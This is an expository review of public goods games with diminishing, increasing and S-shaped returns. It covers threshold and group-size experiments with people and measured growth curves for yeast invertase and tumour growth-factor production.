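Experimenters describe the incentive in a threshold game by its *step return*, the group's total benefit divided by the cost of reaching the threshold. In the five-player step row, the good is worth 125 to the group and three contributions cost 18, so the step return is about 7. People contribute more when the step return is higher, both in comparisons of past experiments and in direct tests. In a pure equilibrium it should make no difference, because exactly three players contribute whether the good is worth 25 or 50 to each player. The effect makes sense if players are unsure whether the others will contribute, since a more valuable good justifies a bigger risk.

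Seed money helps, as the theory predicts, when a high fixed cost makes it hard to start providing a good. Bracha, Menietti and Vesterlund (2011), whose experiment Menietti and colleagues describe, had pairs of players contribute to a good with no fixed cost, a small one or a large one. When the fixed cost was high enough, players who gave simultaneously often failed to provide the good, and letting one of them give first solved the problem. When the fixed cost was low, a visible first gift did not help. Players gave more than the equilibrium amount when they gave simultaneously, and this extra giving disappeared when they gave in turn.

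In a field experiment, List and Reiley sent fundraising appeals to 3,000 households. The appeals raised more when they announced more seed money and when they promised refunds. A large first gift may also reassure donors that a project is worth supporting, so the effect of seed money need not come from the threshold. Tabarrok proposed paying people who pledged to a project if it fails, and experimental crowdfunding games support this idea. The payments worked well even when only early contributors received them.

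A threshold with refunds can also raise contributions above the efficient level. Menietti, Morelli and Vesterlund (2012) found this in an experiment where pairs of players faced a target above that level and got their money back if they missed it. A fundraiser who can commit to a goal may therefore collect more than donors would ideally spend.

A goal can also reduce donors' uncertainty about whether the good will be provided. Menietti and colleagues describe another two-player experiment, in which Menietti (2012) found that announcing a goal raised donations. Donations were no higher when the goal also reduced this uncertainty, but players coordinated better on equal contributions and so earned more.

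### Returns that level off as groups grow

Capraro and Barcelo (2015), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas II. Curvilinear effect*, recruited 1,195 people online to play a game once. Contributing cost 10 cents and paid 5 cents to every member, but contributions beyond the tenth added nothing. A self-interested player would never contribute in a group of any size. Groups ranged from 3 to 100 people, with about 100 participants at each of 12 sizes.

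The share of contributors rose with group size up to 15 people and then slowly declined. The fitted lines imply a rise of about 23 percentage points from 3 to 15 people, then a fall of about 15 points from 15 to 100. In earlier work, the same researchers found that larger groups cooperated more if the benefit from full cooperation grew in proportion to group size, and less if that benefit stayed the same.

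Self-interest explains neither the rise nor the fall in cooperation, but concern for the group might. A contribution costs 10 cents and creates 25 cents of benefit in a group of five, or 50 cents in a group of ten. In a much larger group, ten others may well have contributed already, and then one more contribution helps nobody. The fall is less certain than the rise. Capraro and Barcelo chose a group size of 15 as the turning point because cooperation was highest there in their data, which makes a fall beyond that size easier to find, and a single smooth curve through all 12 group sizes showed no significant pattern.

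### The missing comparison

Large recent experiments have mostly tested factors other than diminishing or increasing returns. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), with 7,100 participants, varied the return on each contribution, the number of rounds, the group size and the cost of punishing free-riders, but apparently not whether returns rose or fell as total contributions grew.

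*Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) reports an experiment in 134 Honduran villages, where groups of five played ten rounds with linear returns. Each person could give up to 12 lempiras a round and always lost money by giving. Purely self-interested players would therefore give nothing, but some groups settled into lasting high contributions and others into lasting low ones. People's responses to one another can thus produce two lasting outcomes even when returns are linear, so observing both outcomes does not prove that returns are convex.

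None of these experiments compares concave with convex returns to total contributions while keeping the benefit of full contribution the same. Baker and Halloran come closest, but they compared rising returns with constant ones, and no contribution repaid the person who made it until the bonus was within reach. Potters and Suetens matched the payoffs carefully, but their games had no start-up problem. The concave and convex rows of the five-player example would make a more direct test, because they differ only in the order of the marginal returns.

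## Return curves measured in microbes and tumours

Experiments on cells avoid two problems with experiments on people. Human subjects may misread instructions or contribute out of generosity, and the experimenter has to invent the return function. Many cells release substances that help all nearby cells grow, so biologists can measure the return function by adding known amounts of such a substance to a culture and recording how growth responds. Growth is also the payoff in the replicator equation.

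A growth curve gives only part of a return function. It relates growth to the concentration of the substance, but the return also depends on how much one producer adds to that concentration and how many cells share it.

### Yeast and sucrose

Baker's yeast prefers glucose and fructose, but it can live on sucrose by making invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into those two sugars. The splitting happens near the cell wall, and according to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, the producer captures only about 1 per cent of the resulting sugar, while the rest diffuses away to nearby cells. Making invertase therefore contributes to a public good, but it slows the producer's own growth.

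Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden (2009), in *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast*, grew ordinary yeast together with a strain that cannot make invertase. They also measured growth at different sugar concentrations and found sharply diminishing returns. Growth rose roughly as the concentration to the power of 0.15, so doubling the sugar raises growth by only 11 per cent, and cutting it to 1 per cent of its original level halves growth.

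A simple model shows why this curve allows both strains to persist. Let x be the share of producers, ε the fraction of its sugar that a producer keeps, and c the cost of making invertase. If the sugar available when everyone produces counts as 1, the growth rates are

producer: [ε + (1 − ε)x]^α − c

non-producer: [(1 − ε)x]^α.

If growth were proportional to sugar (α = 1), producers would grow faster by ε − c whatever the value of x, so one strain would always replace the other. With α = 0.15 and ε = 0.01, the advantage of keeping some sugar depends on how common producers are. A lone producer can grow at half the full rate on the 1 per cent of its sugar that it keeps, while the non-producers around it have almost no sugar. When everyone produces, keeping that 1 per cent adds only 0.15 per cent to growth.

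Suppose that making invertase reduces growth by 0.5 per cent of the full rate. Linear returns would leave only producers, but the measured curve gives a stable mixture with about 24 per cent producers. If the reduction is 2 per cent, linear returns would leave no producers, while the measured curve gives a mixture with about 4 per cent.

The experiments agreed with the prediction of a stable mixture. Each strain spread when it was rare, so cultures moved towards the same mixture whether they started with mostly producers or very few, as in the snowdrift game. *Games microbes play*, the abstract of a 2010 talk about the experiments, adds that ordinary yeast makes less invertase when glucose is plentiful. The yeast therefore contributes mainly when others do not, which is close to a best response under concave returns.

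### Growth factors in pancreatic tumours

Cancer cells release growth factors, which are proteins that make cells divide or keep them alive. Archetti, Ferraro and Christofori (2015), in *Heterogeneity for IGF-II production maintained by public goods dynamics*, studied one called IGF-II in cells from mouse pancreatic tumours. Some of the cells made IGF-II, and others came from mice without the gene for it.

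Without added IGF-II, the non-producers grew more slowly. With plenty of IGF-II, they grew faster than the producers, which shows that making it slows a cell's growth. They also outgrew producers in liquid taken from a producer culture, so they could benefit from what other cells had released. Archetti and colleagues reported that the non-producers' growth was an S-shaped function of the IGF-II concentration. Their model therefore predicted a stable mixture of the two types, with a tipping point at a lower share of producers, as in the S-shaped row of the five-player example.

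They tested this by varying the amount of serum, a nutrient fluid that contains growth factors. More serum makes the cells' own IGF-II less valuable but doesn't change the burden of making it. When serum made up 10 per cent of the medium, the producers declined rapidly. At intermediate levels the two types coexisted, but producers died out if the culture started with very few of them. With more serum, the stable share of producers fell and the starting share they needed to survive rose, as the model predicted.

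These predictions gave only a direction, because Archetti and colleagues had not fitted the model to the data. Kimmel, Gerlee and colleagues (2019) later did so in *Neighborhood size-effects shape growing population dynamics in evolutionary public goods games*. At 5 per cent serum, they estimated a tipping point near 24 per cent producers and a stable mixture near 78 per cent. They had to assume group sizes between 4 and 40, because nobody had measured how many cells share the IGF-II.

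The cultures grew fastest with an intermediate share of producers, faster than with producers alone. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) reached a similar conclusion about yeast in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*. Both results resemble the concave row, where the fifth contributor gives up more than the group gains.

In *Collapse of Intra-Tumor Cooperation Induced by Engineered Defector Cells*, Archetti (2021) repeated the test with four kinds of cancer cell. Each culture started with 99 per cent producers and 1 per cent non-producers. The table gives the estimated cost of production as a share of its benefit, and what happened to the non-producers at each level of serum.

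| Cancer (growth factor) | Cost/benefit | 2% serum | 5% serum | 10% serum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic (IGF-II) | 0.28 | did not spread | coexisted | took over |
| Multiple myeloma (IL-6) | 0.33 | coexisted | took over | took over |
| Lung (IL-6) | 0.04 | coexisted | coexisted | coexisted |
| Mesothelioma (PDGF-D) | 0.02 | did not spread | did not spread | perhaps spread slowly |

Non-producers took over only where production slowed growth relatively strongly, which fits the theory. The difference between the last two rows is harder to explain. In both, non-producers with plenty of growth factor grew only about 2 per cent faster than producers, and neither difference was statistically significant. Archetti also suggests that the large deletion used to create the mesothelioma non-producers may have harmed them in other ways.

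### Why tumours may recover from treatment

A drug that removes a growth factor should slow a tumour at first. But if the benefit is S-shaped, removing some of the growth factor can make producing it worthwhile for more cells. Archetti and colleagues suggest this may explain why some patients relapse.

The S-shaped row of the five-player example shows how this could happen. Three players contribute at a cost of 6 each, and every player gets a benefit of 19. If a drug cancels one contribution, the marginal returns become 0, 2, 8, 9 and 4. A fourth player now gains by contributing, which returns the benefit to 19. If the drug cancels a second contribution, the fifth player joins and the benefit is again 19. Cancelling a third lowers the benefit to 10, but all five still contribute because the last contribution returns 8. They stop only when the drug cancels four contributions.

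The drug's speed also matters. If it cancels three contributions at once, while only three players are contributing, a fourth contribution would return just 2, so nobody joins. The existing contributors gain nothing by continuing, and contributions collapse. In *Dynamics of growth factor production in monolayers of cancer cells*, Archetti (2013) also found in simulations that treatment worked only if it removed almost all of the growth factor almost immediately.

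In 2021 Archetti tested the alternative of introducing non-producers and letting them spread. In the pancreatic cultures at 10 per cent serum, the final population grew 72 per cent more slowly than the original one. A temporary increase in serum could also push a stable mixture past its tipping point. When Archetti lowered the serum again, the producers kept declining, although the two types would have coexisted at that level if the culture had started with mostly producers. The temporary increase therefore eventually slowed the cells' growth. This is still far from being a treatment, since doctors would have to find a growth factor that is essential to the tumour and takes cells a lot of resources to make, and then get the altered cells into the tumour.

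### When should bacteria start producing?

Many bacteria make public goods only when enough of them are present. They release a signalling molecule and switch on certain genes when its concentration is high, a process called *quorum sensing*. In *Why do bacteria regulate public goods by quorum sensing?*, Heilmann, Krishna and Kerr (2015) asked how much each cell should produce at each population size. The cells in their model are genetically identical, so there is no free-riding, and the problem resembles that of the single owner of all the homes near a threatened school.

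Whether cooperation can be sustained depends on how the benefit rises with the concentration of the public good. Some bacteria release enzymes that cut up proteins too large for a cell to absorb. An enzyme that cuts from the end of a protein releases a usable piece each time, so returns diminish from the start. An enzyme that cuts at random places at first produces fragments that are still too large, so returns increase until the fragments are small enough.

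With Heilmann and colleagues' parameters and concave benefits, cells should start producing at a population of 25 (in the model's units). Production per cell should rise smoothly to 0.25 at a population of 100 and then fall, because a large population needs less from each cell. If the benefit is convex at first, cells should produce nothing until the population reaches about 49 and then jump to about 0.41 each. Even above that size, producing too little can be worse than producing nothing. This is the same start-up problem as before, but here the cells can avoid it by all switching on together.

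The signal can sharpen the switch by increasing its own production. Heilmann and colleagues therefore expect stronger feedback for goods with increasing returns. With too much feedback, though, a shrinking population keeps producing well below the size at which production began. Bacteria whose numbers often fall slowly should do best with moderate feedback.

Biologists have measured few of the return curves needed to test these predictions. Quorum sensing alone would not show that returns are increasing, because the best level of production depends on population size even when returns diminish.

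### Could the mixtures arise without curvature?

Producers might survive simply because they keep part of what they make. Li and Thirumalai (*Share, but unequally*, 2018) applied this idea to the IGF-II experiments. They also refitted the growth curve with the Hill equation, a standard formula for how cells respond to a substance, and got an exponent of 0.7. An exponent of 1 or less means returns diminish from the start. An S-shaped logistic curve fitted less well but led to similar predictions. The curve that Archetti and colleagues called S-shaped may therefore be concave.

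If producers and non-producers receive equal amounts of IGF-II, producers always grow more slowly because they have to make it, and they die out. If producers receive more and growth rises linearly with IGF-II, their advantage increases as they become more common, which creates a tipping point but no stable mixture. If producers receive more and returns diminish, their advantage first grows and then shrinks as all the cells approach their maximum growth. When producers receive ten times as much IGF-II as non-producers, with 3 per cent serum, Li and Thirumalai's model has a tipping point at 7 per cent producers, and its equations imply a stable mixture at about 83 per cent.

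Private retention can therefore create a tipping point just as the convex part of an S-shaped curve can, so the tipping point in the IGF-II cultures is weak evidence of increasing returns. The stable mixture is better evidence of diminishing returns, because it still requires them in these models. The tipping point in Li and Thirumalai's model also depends on the questionable assumption that a rare producer gets almost nothing from its own output. In the yeast model, by contrast, keeping some of the sugar helps a producer most when producers are rare.

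The two explanations of the tumour mixtures are more similar than they appear, because when only ten cells share a growth factor, a producer always benefits from its own output. Producers therefore receive more on average than non-producers, even if each group shares equally. Explaining the yeast mixture requires both curved returns and producers that keep extra sugar, because in a well-mixed flask non-producers would always outcompete producers that kept no extra sugar.

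Cells also tend to have relatives as neighbours, so producers may mostly benefit other producers. Archetti (2014), in *Stable Heterogeneity for the Production of Diffusible Factors in Cell Populations*, simulated cells on a grid to test whether this clustering was enough to sustain a mixture. With linear returns one type always died out, while concave returns allowed coexistence only under narrow conditions and S-shaped returns allowed it widely. In an earlier model by István Scheuring, with cells arranged in a line, the types occasionally coexisted under linear returns. Clustering could therefore sustain a mixture without curved returns, but it probably does not explain these experiments. The yeast mixtures formed in well-mixed cultures. The pancreatic cells grew in a layer, where clusters could form, but in the long experiments Archetti regularly moved them to new flasks, which broke up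 the clusters.

Applying the culture results to living tissue is more doubtful. Growth factors may help a tumour in ways that cannot be seen in culture, and healthy cells nearby may supply them as well. A solid tumour also has more cells within a given distance than a single layer does. Archetti acknowledges that the steepness of the return function, the position of its steep part and the group size are unknown, and that the two IGF-II cell lines differ in more than that gene. In a patient, different types of cell could also coexist because they suit different parts of the tumour, or because one has not yet replaced the other. Neither explanation requires a curved return function, so a mixture of cell types in a tumour is weak evidence about the function's shape.

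The yeast result may not describe wild populations either. In *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, Bozdag and Greig (2014) examined 110 wild strains and found that all of them made invertase. The only genetic variants were three strains from sugary nectar, which made more than the others.
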